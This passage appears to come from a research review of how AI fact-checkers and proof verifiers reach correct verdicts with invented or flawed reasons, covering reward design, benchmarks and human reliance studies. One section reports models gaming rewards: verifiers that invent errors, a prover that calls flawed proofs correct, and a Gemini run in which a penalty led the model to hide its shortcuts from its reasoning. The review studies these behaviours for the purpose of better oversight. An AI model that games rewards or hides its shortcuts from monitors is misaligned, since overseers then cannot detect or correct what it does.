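| Stance alignment | A passage that the judge marked, with enough confidence, as pointing the same way as the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | For "supported", evidence that covers the whole claim, by the judge's own estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict declaration | A "conflicting evidence" verdict if, and only if, passages point both ways | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution review | For claims about what someone said, evidence of who said what and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
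| **Total** | | **24** | **10** | **5** | **9** |

The system gave the verdict "not enough information" on 34 claims whose gold label was "supported" or "refuted". For 33 of them, the judge had received the complete annotated evidence. The judge itself returned "not enough information" on 15 of these. On the other 18, it returned a different verdict, which the rules changed to "not enough information".

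Some of the judge's abstentions are defensible. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the judge did not treat this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. A film can be both, so the gold label may be the weaker judgement. On four AVeriTeC claims, the evidence showed that the story came from a satirical or fabricated source, but the judge replied that this established nothing about the event itself. Four others needed a calculation or an evaluation that the judge did not make. Claude proposed these explanations from the saved replies, and no independent annotator validated them. The counts of 15 abstentions and 18 overturned verdicts come directly from the records.

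Ten of the 18 overturned verdicts had been correct. In three of those ten, the judge had not marked any single passage as matching the verdict, in two cases because two passages each supported part of the claim. The rule required one passage that was sufficient on its own, so it overturned verdicts that the evidence justified.

The attribution review, which starts whenever a claim contains a reporting word, blocked the other seven. One claim was that Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case "had been declared" by March 11, 2020. The judge refuted it with a passage stating that there were no confirmed cases on that date, but the word "declared" triggered a review, which blocked the verdict. Another review started because the program mistook the noun "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" for a verb.

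Five of the remaining eight were contradictions like the Labor Day one. In each case the reasoning correctly concluded "refuted" but the verdict field read "supported". The stance rule detected the contradiction but could only abstain, so it replaced the wrong verdict with an abstention, which was also wrong.

### The cost of forcing consistency

On the 100 AVeriTeC claims, the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that always answering "refuted" would score. They had almost no net effect on the two Wikipedia datasets. The before and after figures come from the same replies, so random variation between runs cannot explain the loss. Each of the thirteen set-ups that used these four rules alone lost six to nine correct AVeriTeC verdicts because of them. When the system had to search full collections of web documents, the rules removed 14 correct verdicts and added one,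 lowering accuracy from 49% to 36%. Pavlíček and colleagues had used all these claims while developing the system, so the loss on new claims could differ.

They also gave ten models, ranging from nine to 122 billion parameters, identical evidence for the 293 claims. This experiment left out the attribution review and used an earlier prompt, and nobody checked whether the evidence was complete. The rules lowered the number of correct verdicts for seven models, raised it for two and left it unchanged for one. The changes ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of fifteen. The model with the largest loss often returned "supported" while marking the evidence as covering too little of the claim, and this combination triggered the coverage rule 15 times. The number of correct verdicts lost to a rule therefore depends partly on how reliably a model fills in the fields that the rule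 checks.

Across the ten models, the rules changed 114 verdicts to "not enough information"; 57 of these verdicts had been correct and 57 wrong. Only 22 of the wrong verdicts became correct, because the other 35 claims had a different gold label. Changing those 35 did not raise accuracy, although a reader might well prefer no answer to a wrong one. Pavlíček and colleagues do not recommend removing the rules, since they think readers gain little from a verdict with no supporting passage. They recommend scoring a system's verdicts both before and after validation, so that errors introduced by the rules are not attributed to the model.

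When the verdict field contradicts the judge's assessment of the passages, a program could use the verdict implied by that assessment instead of abstaining. This would have corrected all five contradictions in the main experiment. Eight of the ten models produced such contradictions, 27 in total, and the assessment matched the gold label in 19. In the other eight cases, the program would have given a wrong verdict, replacing a correct one wherever the verdict field was right.

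*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of contradiction from GPT-5-mini, which had to decide whether a grader's criticism of a draft was correct. In one case, the model rightly concluded in its rationale that the grader was mistaken, but endorsed the criticism in its verdict. In another, it wrongly rejected a valid criticism in its rationale, but accepted it in its verdict. The researchers did not measure how often either happened. Since either the rationale or the verdict can be wrong, detecting a contradiction is not enough to determine which to keep, and forcing them to agree will sometimes remove a correct verdict.

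## Training and testing verifiers on more than the label

Developers often train verifiers with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a program assigns the answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a correct verdict with an invented reason gets the same reward as one with a sound reason, so training reinforces both.

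Rewarding a model only for correct labels discourages faulty reasoning that leads to wrong verdicts, because a model that guesses can score higher by reading the evidence. This incentive is weaker when one label dominates, as "refuted" does in AVeriTeC. The reward doesn't discourage faulty reasoning that reliably produces the right label.

Some of the most detailed work on alternatives concerns mathematical proofs. Like a fact-checker, a proof verifier reads a text, gives a verdict and lists its reasons. Experts can also tell whether an error it reports is real.

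### Invented errors in DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to score proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scores 0. The verifier first summarises the problems it has found and then gives its score. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, and the first version of the reward compared the two scores:

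reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|)

The format term is 1 if the response contains a summary and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on whether the reported problems exist, so the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the errors.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier. It reads the proof and the verifier's analysis, and judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. Its own grade then became a third factor in the reward:

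reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|) × quality of the analysis

The table shows the effect on three invented responses to a proof that experts scored 0.

| Response | Quality of the analysis | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores it 0 and names the fatal error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores it 0 and names an error that isn't there | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores it 0.5 and names the fatal error as a minor one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

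The first formula gives the invented error twice the score of the real error that the verifier underrated, while the second gives the real error the higher score.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. A test of score accuracy alone would have missed the improvement. The average also covers wrong scores and sound proofs, and an analysis can lose half a mark, so 0.85 doesn't mean that 15% of correct scores had wrong reasons. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because the meta-verifier that measured it had also supplied the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned what this particular grader accepts.

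Shao and colleagues found that checking a reported error is easier than finding one, and used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof receives a 1. This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

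They also applied the idea to the model that writes the proofs, which tended to label its own work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward weights the proof at 0.76 and the model's assessment of the proof at 0.24. A worthless proof therefore earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes its faults, and nothing if the model labels it correct.

### Finding the error that experts found

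*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verifiers reject a bad proof for the right reason. Its verifier benchmark has 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems. Experts read each proof to the end, because early errors are often harmless. They marked and explained the recoverable errors and the first fatal one.

A verifier has to judge each proof and explain its verdict. The verdict-only score ignores the explanation. For the matched score, another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the explanation with the experts' notes. This model is a poor proof verifier itself, but the comparison is a much easier task because it is given the answer, and it agreed with expert assessments 96.7% of the time.

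The table shows seven of the eleven models. The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, is the share of correct rejections whose explanation failed the comparison. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on valid and invalid proofs.

| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a matching explanation | Correct rejections that failed to match | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, matched |
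|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% | 51.5% | 23% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 50.8% | 22% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 20% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 32.0% | 17% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 8% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

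Across all eleven models, about 21% of correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. This rate is a share of correct verdicts, as a wrong-reason rate should be, but it covers only invalid proofs. Accuracy on valid proofs hardly changed under the stricter score, presumably because a verifier that accepts a proof has no fatal error to identify. About half of the proofs seem to be valid, so GPT-5.5's wrong-reason rate over all its correct verdicts would be closer to 12%.

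Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the fewest invalid proofs, but its explanations for those rejections were the most reliable. Perhaps it rejects a proof only when the error is clear. That can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss-120b was about as lenient and its explanations failed twice as often. GPT-5.5 was too strict. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and for 94 of them it treated a minor issue, such as a conventional omission, as a real error.

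These rates are probably higher than those for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which repeated runs of a verifier disagreed and dropped those that were easy to judge.

They also used the comparison with expert notes as a training reward. The table shows a 35-billion-parameter model's results on 94 held-out proofs.

| Training | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
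|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and explanation | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |

Rewarding the explanation improved the verdicts slightly, but the difference in rejections was fewer than five proofs. Later adding more correct proofs to the training data raised balanced F1 by 12.7 points. All these scores measure only the verdicts, so they don't show how much the new reward improved the explanations.

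### Right place, right reason

Matching can require a verifier to locate an error or to explain it as well. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) did both. In its method, a language model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each module separately. In one olympiad solution, an early step proves that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The error is easier to notice when the two statements are side by side than when pages of algebra separate them.

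The strictest of their three tests uses 16 proofs of research-level problems, in which human referees had found 24 errors. A verifier has to quote the faulty passage and say what is wrong with it, and GPT-5.5 judges whether the objection matches a referee's. In a single run, the modular method caught 66% of the errors the referees had found, compared with 54% for a model that read the whole proof, a difference of only about three errors. About three-quarters of the errors each method reported were real. GPT-5.5 was also the verifier and had compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports.

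Scoring verdicts alone would be a weak test here. Thirteen of the 16 proofs are flawed, so a verifier that rejected every proof would be right 81% of the time.

Barkallah and colleagues also used a set of 200 competition proofs with a label for every step, so verifiers can be scored on whole proofs and on individual steps. A verifier that objects to a sound step and misses the faulty one still gets credit for rejecting the proof, but the step-level score counts one false alarm and one miss. After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, the modular method and the ordinary one each found around 90% of the faulty steps, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer sound ones. On whole proofs, the modular method had much better recall but no consistent advantage in precision.

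*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested only whether models could locate errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 produced 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers, each with an inserted error that invalidates one of the paper's main claims. Five models then listed up to ten suspect passages in order of importance. A model succeeded if any of its passages matched the text affected by the inserted error.

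| Model | Found with one passage | Found with up to ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% |

Every altered version contains an error, so a model that always answered "flawed" would get every verdict right. Even GPT-5 put the inserted error first in only 9% of them. The scores are low partly because Xi and colleagues discarded any error that the model inserting it could find afterwards. The models tested are also from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

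A model's score depends heavily on how many guesses it makes. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically listed nine passages and Gemini four, which helps explain why DeepSeek overtook two models that had beaten it on the first guess. Similarly, a fact-checker that lists ten objections to a claim is more likely to include the right one, so a fair test has to limit the list or penalise false objections. FLAWS also credits a model that flags the right passage for the wrong reason.

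### Training fact-checkers on selected rationales

A common way to train a small fact-checking model is to have larger models write rationales for claims with known labels, then keep every rationale that ends in the correct label. Wang, Miao and colleagues collected 316,000 labelled claims and had three models write a rationale for each. About 598,000 of the 948,000 rationales ended in the correct label and passed basic checks of format and length.

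This filter removes rationales that lead to a wrong verdict, but it keeps those that reach the right verdict by luck. The small model then learns to imitate their invented sources and irrelevant steps along with the sound reasoning. LonsRex, an alternative from Wang, Miao and colleagues, ranks the remaining rationales by how much their steps contribute to a small model's confidence in the verdict. It also favours kinds of check that are influential in several rationales for the same claim. They trained on the 200,000 highest-ranked rationales.

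The table gives verdict accuracy in percent, averaged over their four test sets, for two small models with 4 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training data | Examples | 4B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without rationales | 316,000 | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| All rationales with a correct label | 598,000 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| The same, from the best single source | About 200,000 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
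| Rationales chosen by LonsRex | 200,000 | 83.1 | 81.8 |

Training with LonsRex beat training on the full label-filtered set by 7.3 points for the larger model and 4.4 for the smaller, using a third of the data. The gain over the best single source was about four points for the larger model and three for the smaller, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding the weaker sources. The 22.97% improvement in the paper's abstract compares the trained models with the same models before training, and most of it comes from training on rationales at all.

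These results are all for verdicts, so they don't establish that the rationales became more accurate. Wang, Miao and colleagues had a language model grade the rationales, but the grade closest to correctness, "misleadingness", measures whether a rationale agrees with the gold label, so a rationale that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons would still do well. They also compared LonsRex's rationales with those of larger models, but not with those of a small model trained on label-filtered data.

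The selection method has the same weakness. A step scores well if it makes a model more confident, and a false step can do that. "Work on the Tarn Bridge began only in 1936" would strongly support the verdict "refuted", so LonsRex could prefer it to a true but less decisive statement. The sufficiency formula also seems to work against its stated aim. The paper describes a good rationale as one in which a few steps are enough, but the formula gives a higher score to a rationale whose three most influential steps fall short of the full argument.

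Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Co-FactChecker*, wrote criteria that address the content of the reasoning directly. In their system, a fact-checker comments on a model's written reasoning, and a second model edits the reasoning to match. A reward model chooses between possible edits. A corrected step has to meet four criteria:

- It is logically sound and the evidence directly supports it.
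- It follows the fact-checker's comment.
- It contains no speculation beyond the evidence.
- It addresses the exact claim, or a more harmful reading of it.

A separate set of criteria, used to choose between complete answers, also requires the label and the published explanation to reflect all the important steps in the reasoning. If the reasoning finds a claim partly true, a label of plain "false" counts as an inconsistency. This would catch contradictions like the one in the Labor Day example.

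Sahnan and colleagues use these criteria while the system runs and do not train the verifier on them. The criteria had a modest effect. Removing the reward model for edits lowered the verdict F1 score from 0.28 to 0.26 on one dataset and from 0.32 to 0.29 on another. A score for how well the reasoning agreed with a professional fact-check fell by 0.02 and 0.03. Using the other criteria to choose the best of several complete answers raised verdict F1 by 0.01 and slightly lowered the reasoning score. In these tests, a language model that could read the published fact-check played the human's role, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of how well the system performs unaided.

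### The risk of hiding bad reasons

The main objection to rewarding rationales is that a model may learn to write better reasons without reasoning any better. An accident at Google gives this objection some support. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized shortcuts, meaning ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's use of shortcut-related terms fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

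*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training. In a comparable run where the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

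How far the result applies to rationale rewards depends on how a model can avoid losing reward. In Google's run, the model could stop mentioning shortcuts. That would not work with the meta-verifier, because a verifier must name a real problem to justify scoring a flawed proof 0. Kong and colleagues' reward is even stricter, since the explanation has to agree with the experts' notes. A fact-checking reward could similarly require the sentence that gives the Tarn Bridge's opening date. A grader can look for that sentence in the evidence regardless of how the model reached its verdict.

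Checking rationales against outside evidence can therefore make them more correct, but it cannot make them faithful. Suppose a model rejects the Tarn Bridge claim because it rejects most claims, then searches the page for support and quotes the right sentence. The rationale gets full reward, and further training may only make the model better at finding support for verdicts it has already reached. This doesn't harm a reader who wants to know when the bridge opened, but it makes the model's habit of rejecting claims harder for a developer to detect, because the bad rationales that would have revealed it have disappeared.

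The Google result applies more directly to rewards that only penalise bad statements. If a model loses reward for every speculative sentence and gains nothing for completeness, it can delete the speculation and keep the verdict that depended on it. Sahnan and colleagues' rule against speculation could have this effect if used alone as a training reward. Their consistency criteria would not prevent it, because they cover only the steps the model writes down.

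One precaution is to base rewards on the published rationale but not on the model's reasoning. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier grades the verifier's final response, and Dragan and Popa cite their accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The separation may be imperfect, since the same model writes both and training on the rationale could change the reasoning.

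Researchers can also test a verifier with a grader that played no part in its training. Part of Dey and Collomosse's gain in supported verdicts disappeared when one model guided their system and a different one evaluated it. The rise in DeepSeekMath-V2's analysis scores from 0.85 to 0.96 would be more convincing if experts had graded the analyses before and after training. For fact-checkers, researchers could also test, before and after training, whether removing the cited evidence changes the verdicts. If the rationales improve but the verdicts depend on the evidence no more than before, the training has probably changed only how the rationales are written.

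## How readers respond to wrong rationales

A reader of a fact-check may accept its verdict, its rationale, both or neither. Most experiments have measured only whether readers accept the right verdict, and have focused on cases where the system's verdict is wrong.

### Explanations compared with search results

In an early experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset whose writers had tried to mislead other people with facts from Wikipedia. Five groups of 16 saw different material: the claim alone, ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation based on those passages, the passages and the explanation together, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they used gave the right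 verdict on 78% of the claims.

The table gives the readers' accuracy, with the claims divided by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict.

| What readers saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, readers were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had seen only the claim. Si and colleagues call this over-reliance. Accuracy was 35% with a wrong explanation alone and 43% when the passages were added, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small.

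Showing readers arguments on both sides reduced over-reliance but lowered their accuracy by 14 points on the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly. Those made up 78% of the claims, so readers' overall accuracy comes to about 69%, lower than with one explanation. ChatGPT could argue well for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He ranks fifth, but ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that he was third.

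An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not help them overrule incorrect advice, which they did in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them.

Si and colleagues classed each explanation by its verdict and did not grade its reasoning, so the 87% covers both sound and unsound rationales. The participants' comments give some idea of how the reasoning affected them. When readers correctly overruled an explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about the burial of Charles Evans Hughes false and then gave facts that supported the claim, much like the Labor Day example. When readers wrongly rejected a correct verdict, the explanation had wrong or poor reasoning in 25% of cases. That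 is only about eight judgments, but it suggests that a bad rationale can lead a reader to reject a correct verdict.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this case directly, though with moral judgements and not factual claims. They took 400 scenarios, each a picture with a short description, from a benchmark that labels the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, wrote step-by-step reasoning for a verdict that matched the label and for one that did not. Park and colleagues left some of this reasoning unaltered and planted one of three errors in the rest:

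- an omission, which removes a step the verdict depends on and smooths over the gap
- a contradiction, which reverses a step so that it conflicts with an earlier one
- a hallucination, which adds a plausible detail found in neither the picture nor the text

Each of 800 crowdworkers read one piece of reasoning. They said whether it contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The paper's main results pool right and wrong verdicts, but an appendix separates them. Each percentage below is based on responses from about 100 people.

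| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Trust, right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 3.02 |

When the verdict was right, readers missed about half of the contradictions and hallucinations and more than two-thirds of the omissions. When the verdict was wrong, they reported more errors in both altered and unaltered reasoning, and the gap between the two stayed about the same. For contradictions, the gap was 51 points with a right verdict and 55 with a wrong one. A wrong verdict seems to have made readers more suspicious without making them better at telling good reasoning from bad. Some of their suspicion may have been justified, since reasoning that leads to a wrong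 verdict probably has a weak step.

The last two columns show that readers agreed less with a correct verdict when its reasoning was flawed, and trusted the system less. It is reasonable to trust a system less when it reasons badly, but the lower agreement means that some readers came to doubt a correct judgement.

Park and colleagues also found that readers who agreed with a verdict tended to report fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29). They caution that this does not show that agreement makes people less attentive. Noticing an error could equally make them agree less.

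Tone had a smaller effect. Readers reported errors 50.4% of the time when the reasoning was hedged with words such as "might", 47.0% when the wording was neutral, and 40.5% when it used phrases such as "without doubt". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But readers caught 58% of the planted errors on average, which is higher than all three figures, so the figures seem to include unaltered reasoning. Some of the drop may then reflect fewer false alarms. Tone made almost no difference to agreement or trust.

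Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page marks them. Readers may also supply the missing step, or assume the writer found it too obvious to mention. In fact-checking, the equivalent is a rationale that is true but insufficient, such as "work began in 1926" given as the reason for refuting the Tarn Bridge claim.

Six models also had more trouble with omissions, catching between 30% and 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. In a separate test, the detection rate for omissions rose from 31% with a general question about errors to 79% with a prompt that described the three error types, with no more false alarms. With a prompt aimed at missing steps, the rate reached 90%, but half of the sound reasoning was also flagged. Park and colleagues did not test whether describing the error types would help people too.

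### Whether a rationale exposes a wrong answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely improve people's decisions because they seldom help people check the AI's answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a measure called error verifiability, the degree to which a rationale helps a reader judge whether an answer is right.

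Raters judge each answer first without the rationale and then with it. The first judgement sorts the answers into four groups: right answers accepted, right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted, and wrong answers rejected. The score is the average of the raters' accuracy in each group when they see the rationale, so every group counts equally regardless of size.

In an invented example, a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

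| Answer | Judgement without the rationale | Answers | Judged correctly with the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 60 | 57 (95%) |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Wrong | Accepted | 15 | 3 (20%) |

balanced score = (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.65

The rater judges 80 of the 100 answers correctly. A rater who accepted every answer would also judge 80 correctly, but would have a balanced score of only 0.5, because two of the four accuracies would be 1 and the other two 0.

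Zhu and colleagues scored seven models for verifiability on maths and general-knowledge questions, using three small language models as raters. The most accurate models often had the lowest scores. On school maths problems, the small open model OLMo2-7B answered 75.4% correctly and scored 0.760, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9% correctly and scored 0.569. When raters had accepted a wrong answer without a rationale, seeing DeepSeek-V3's rationale led them to catch the error only 7% of the time, compared with 47% for OLMo2-7B's. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which had 90.3% accuracy and the highest verifiability of the seven on competition maths.

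Zhu and colleagues suggest that models become more persuasive as they improve. That is plausible, but a strong model's few wrong answers also tend to be on the hardest questions, where a small rater may miss the error however clear the rationale is. They also describe verifiability as stagnant during the training that follows pretraining, but in their results it rose by 0.05 to 0.13 on all four benchmarks between the first and last versions of both models they tracked. Most of that gain came in the first stage, and the scores changed little after that.

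In one small study, nineteen undergraduates judged whether answers to competition maths problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time without the rationale and 80.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Rewriting rationales in a simpler or more structured style did not reliably help. For knowledge questions, the balanced score rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked each statement and inserted a note beside any that was false or impossible to verify. A fact-checking system could add similar notes to its rationales, but if it has access to a more reliable checker, it might do better to use that checker for the verdict too.

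The error verifiability score does not penalise a wrong reason for a right answer. The false 1936 date for the Tarn Bridge would raise the score because the date leads readers to the right verdict.

### What professional fact-checkers ask for

Professionals have more reason than crowdworkers to check a rationale, because they publish under their own names. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents for about an hour each. Nine wanted automated tools to explain their process, nine raised replicability, nine wanted to be able to verify the tools' output, and eight wanted reasons for the tools' uncertainty.

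The fact-checkers used "process" to mean steps they could repeat, such as which posts the tool had searched, with which keywords, and why it chose one source over another. One fact-checker had received a 20-page technical paper with a tool and could not follow it. Several were unsure how to interpret confidence scores. A Polish fact-checker said that a 70% score with no explanation would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason, such as that a report's author had had papers retracted.

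Only three of the ten raised faithfulness. The others may have cared more about whether they can retrace the argument than about how a model reaches its verdict, which is also how they treat their own work. Some said they sensed by instinct that a claim was false, and one said that research can be chaotic but the published article has to proceed step by step. However, a list of searches is useful only if the tool really made them, so asking to see the tool's process is partly asking for faithfulness.

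The sample is small, three of the ten worked in Poland, and all the interviews were in English. Still, the requests suggest which wrong rationales professionals would catch. An American journalist said she would open every source a tool cited and check what each one said before using the tool's content. This would expose an invented source or a misread date, but it would be less effective against an omission, because every cited source would still support the tool's claims.

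### False reasons for right verdicts

Few experiments have separately tested how readers respond to a right verdict with a wrong rationale. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) left the study of bad explanations for correct answers to future research. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), a much larger experiment with 1,192 participants, tested explanations for wrong verdicts.

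The clearest evidence comes from image recognition. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), 136 people identified birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice and explanation, either of which could be wrong. Incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts, according to a later summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026).

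*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how incorrect explanations of correct advice affect what people learn. In the study, 160 people classified buildings by architectural style with no help, with correct advice alone, or with correct advice and either a correct or an incorrect explanation. People given incorrect explanations performed worse, both while they had the advice and later when they worked alone, and their own accounts of how to tell the styles apart were flawed. The paper's review of earlier work lists ten studies of correct advice with correct explanations and only three of correct advice with incorrect ones.

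| Study | Task | Wrong verdicts | Right verdict, wrong rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Factual claims | Yes | Not separated |
| Zhu and colleagues | Maths and knowledge questions | Yes | Not separated |
| Park and colleagues | Moral judgements | Yes | Yes, in an appendix |
| Morrison and colleagues | Bird species | Yes | Yes |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Architectural styles | No | Yes |

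None of the three experiments that isolate this case used factual claims. They also used clear errors, either planted or selected, whereas some of the flaws annotators found in CANDY were just weak reasoning. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* notes that such experiments have compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones without varying the degree of correctness.

In fact-checking, the harm could spread beyond the original claim. Someone who reads that work on the Tarn Bridge began only in 1936 learns the right verdict but a false date. If later asked whether the bridge was under construction in 1930, that person will answer wrongly. If a website publishes the rationale, another fact-checking system may retrieve it as evidence. Anyone who knows that work began in 1926 can also use the mistake to discredit the correct verdict. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)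 2.0* (2023) similarly warns that people may reject correct advice because its explanation is inadequate. An experiment could measure the first effect by showing readers a correct verdict with a false reason and asking them about the reason a week later.
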